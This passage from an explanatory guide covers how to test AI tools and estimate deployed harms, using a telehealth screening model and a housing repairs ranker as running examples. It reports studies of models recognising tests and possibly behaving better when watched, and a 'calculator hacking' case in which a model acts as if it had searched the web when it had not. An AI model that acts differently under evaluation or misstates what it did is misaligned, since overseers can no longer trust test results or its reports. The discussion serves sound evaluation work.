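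Suppose the telehealth service stages 300 mock appointments with low scores, and no therapist skips the screening. The true skip rate could still be close to 1%, which would mean up to 6 skipped screenings a year among the 600 people whom the model misses. Lowering that upper bound to one person a year would take about 1,800 mock appointments without a skip.

The trials also have to be independent. If ten therapists each hold 30 of the appointments, and each has a fixed habit of screening or not screening, the test has sampled only ten habits, and the upper bound is about 26%. A model test has the same problem if it uses 300 recordings of the same five people.

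How thoroughly the testers looked also matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports zero events. If observers read only the therapists' notes, and the note template fills in "risk discussed" automatically, they will miss every skipped screening.

An absence of complaints is even weaker evidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Complaints to a housing association have the same weakness, because a tenant whose message sits at the bottom of the queue may never find out why, and so may not complain.

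The rule of three says nothing about 300 generated scenarios, because nobody ran the model or observed a therapist to produce them.

### One trajectory, two tests

Choong and colleagues give each of their financial scenarios an "evaluation objective", a field describing what a test based on that scenario should show. A failure that involves both the model and a person's decision needs at least two objectives, one for each.

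In the model test, the service first decides which scores count as a miss, then runs the tool on recordings of people at acute risk, with no therapist involved. If the model misses 60 of 200 people, the true miss rate is probably between 24% and 37%.

The human test doesn't need the model, because the researchers choose the scores. In mock appointments with actors, therapists see a low score, a high score or no score, assigned at random. The appointments without a score are the baseline. Wrong scores should be about as rare as in real use, or therapists may learn to distrust the scores. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that 12 of the 40 cases in the mammogram experiment Sánchez describes came with a deliberately wrong suggestion. Keeping errors rare requires many more appointments, which is the main drawback of a realistic test.

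Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. Suppose the developer improves the model so that it misses 5% of people at acute risk instead of 30%, or 100 people a year instead of 600. If therapists come to trust the model and skip the screening for 60% of the people it misses, 60 people a year still leave unscreened. Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors.

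Nor can the service borrow the human figure from another field. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong:

| The physician's view of the sources | Decisions | Switched to the wrong answer |
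|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 23 | 15 (65%) |
| None supports it | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Total | 48 | 17 (35%) |

Within one study, the chance that a physician would act on an error varied eightfold. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians judged them for themselves, and one who already doubted an answer might have been more inclined to see support for another. Still, adding citations to a screening tool would be a good reason to repeat the human test, even if the model's error rate stayed the same.

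Published rates can also have the wrong denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), overreliance on automated advice seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

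The strongest evidence for testing people separately from the models comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, some of whom could consult a language model. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than people using their usual sources, such as a search engine. Some of the people using models left out important symptoms, and others didn't take up a model's correct suggestion.

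Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to real people's scores. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But the result is a clear reason not to let a language model play the therapist in the human test.

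### Forecasting deployed behaviour

Even a good test covers far fewer uses than a deployment. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. Several recent papers try to narrow this gap between testing and deployment.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it produced none when they tried it. A few queries are far riskier than the rest. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the risk of the worst query rises in nearly a straight line as the number of queries grows. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor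 of ten of the true value.

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. In the misuse experiments, a language model wrote all of them. The housing association could use 900 generated messages to forecast the ranker's worst mistake on 90,000 generated messages, but real tenants may write very differently. Good-Turing estimates for scenarios have the same limitation.

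*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives rare harmful answers to a single query. The method samples from a less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, then adjusts the results to estimate the original model's rate. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas finding no harmful answers in 500 ordinary samples would only show that the rate is probably below 0.6%. The method could supply the rate of harmful answers to one message in a scenario, but not how often anyone sends such a message.

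OpenAI has tried using real conversations to estimate how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new answers and compared these rates with the rates after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

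The main comparison was between replayed conversations and a set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

Scenarios written to contain harm are similar to the difficult prompts. They are good for discovering how a system can fail, but comparing two rankers on them may not show which will fail less often in January. To estimate that, the association could run last winter's messages through both rankers and count the urgent requests each ranks near the bottom. The counts would not show how staff respond to the ranking.

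Replaying conversations also has limits. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, though it did better where rates changed a lot. The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. They blame differences between the test environment and the live product more than changes in what people asked. They also note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of 1 million.

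Organisations without their own logs can use public conversations, with some loss of accuracy. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

### When a model recognises a test

A realistic scenario may still look like a test to the model. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks, and asked it which came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional tests, largely from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and it labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often.

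The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that test results could be a poor guide to real use if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. It adds that some recognition of tests may be unavoidable, because nobody yet uses these models for many high-stakes tasks. For example, a model told that it controls a city's emergency repairs would have good reason to suspect a test.

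The simplest check is to count how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety tests and in ordinary traffic, and treats a high rate in the tests as a sign that they may be contrived. It also cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six models. Its score was above 0.7 for each model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but the difference could reflect something as harmless as format, and the result doesn't show that it affects the models' behaviour.

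More context can make a simulation more convincing. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the responses of software tools for coding agents. Another model compared each simulated record with the real one and tried to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the simulator had the original conversation, the matching code and examples of past tool responses.

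Strategic good behaviour during testing is hardly a concern for a small classifier such as the repairs ranker. Artificial messages can still mislead the testers, because generated complaints may be tidier than real ones. The association can start from real messages with the personal details removed and change only what the scenario requires, such as the length. For a general-purpose chatbot, the association should also mix the altered messages with unaltered ones and check whether a language model can tell them apart.

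### Who rates severity, and how far they agree

How badly a harm affects each person is separate from how many people it affects. In Barnett and colleagues' user study, members of the public scored scenarios separately for severity, plausibility, magnitude (how many people the harm affects) and whether the harm falls on vulnerable groups. Separate scores are useful here because the expected-harm calculation already counts people. Raters should judge severity for one person so that the number of people isn't counted twice.

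Raters agree most when they judge a specific action against defined levels of harm. Wu and colleagues had 29 physicians, most of them specialists, rate possible actions, such as starting a particular antibiotic, using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm. Wu and colleagues counted ratings within two points of each other as agreement, and by that measure the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions.

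People disagree more about broader harms. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) worked with people with disabilities to write prompts that could lead a chatbot to harm disabled users. Four raters with experience of disability gave each prompt three severity scores, for how urgently someone must respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person. Their agreement was only 0.43 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they rated how harmful the prompts were overall, one rater's typical score was 2 out of 5 and another's was 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. A ranking by several raters may therefore be more dependable than any single score.

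Each rater also gave the highest scores to harms close to their own disability. This seems to conflict with their nearly identical rankings, and four raters are too few to resolve the conflict. But personal experience does help people notice harms. In one of the paper's examples, a person with agoraphobia asks what could go wrong outdoors and gets a comprehensive list. Someone who has lived with agoraphobia would see how the list worsens the fear, but a rater without that experience might think it helpful.

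*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes similar differences between demographic groups, such as men rating the same responses as less toxic than women did. It argues that disagreement between raters is often informative, and that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to harm. For the screening tool, a clinician might rate a missed crisis as by far the worst outcome. A student who once had police at the door after a false alarm might rate an unnecessary emergency call as almost as bad. The service should record both ratings and who gave them.

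The generator's own severity ratings are a poor substitute for people's. In *PluriHarms* (2026), the harm levels assigned when prompts were generated correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings, and people disagreed most about prompts with intermediate to high levels. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) instead uses a model aligned to scores from members of the public. Such a model can rate far more scenarios than people could read, but it can't show how a group missing from the original raters would have scored them.

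Putting very different harms on one scale is also a problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, using five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Treating those thresholds as equivalent values a life at $100,000. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further action. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise the experts' beliefs rather than real-world frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

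The severity levels also only rank harms, so level 5 is worse than level 1 but not necessarily five times worse. Multiplying the number of people harmed by the severity level would treat five cases of minor embarrassment as equal to one death. The telehealth service can avoid this by listing how many people it expects to be harmed at each level, with a range for each number.
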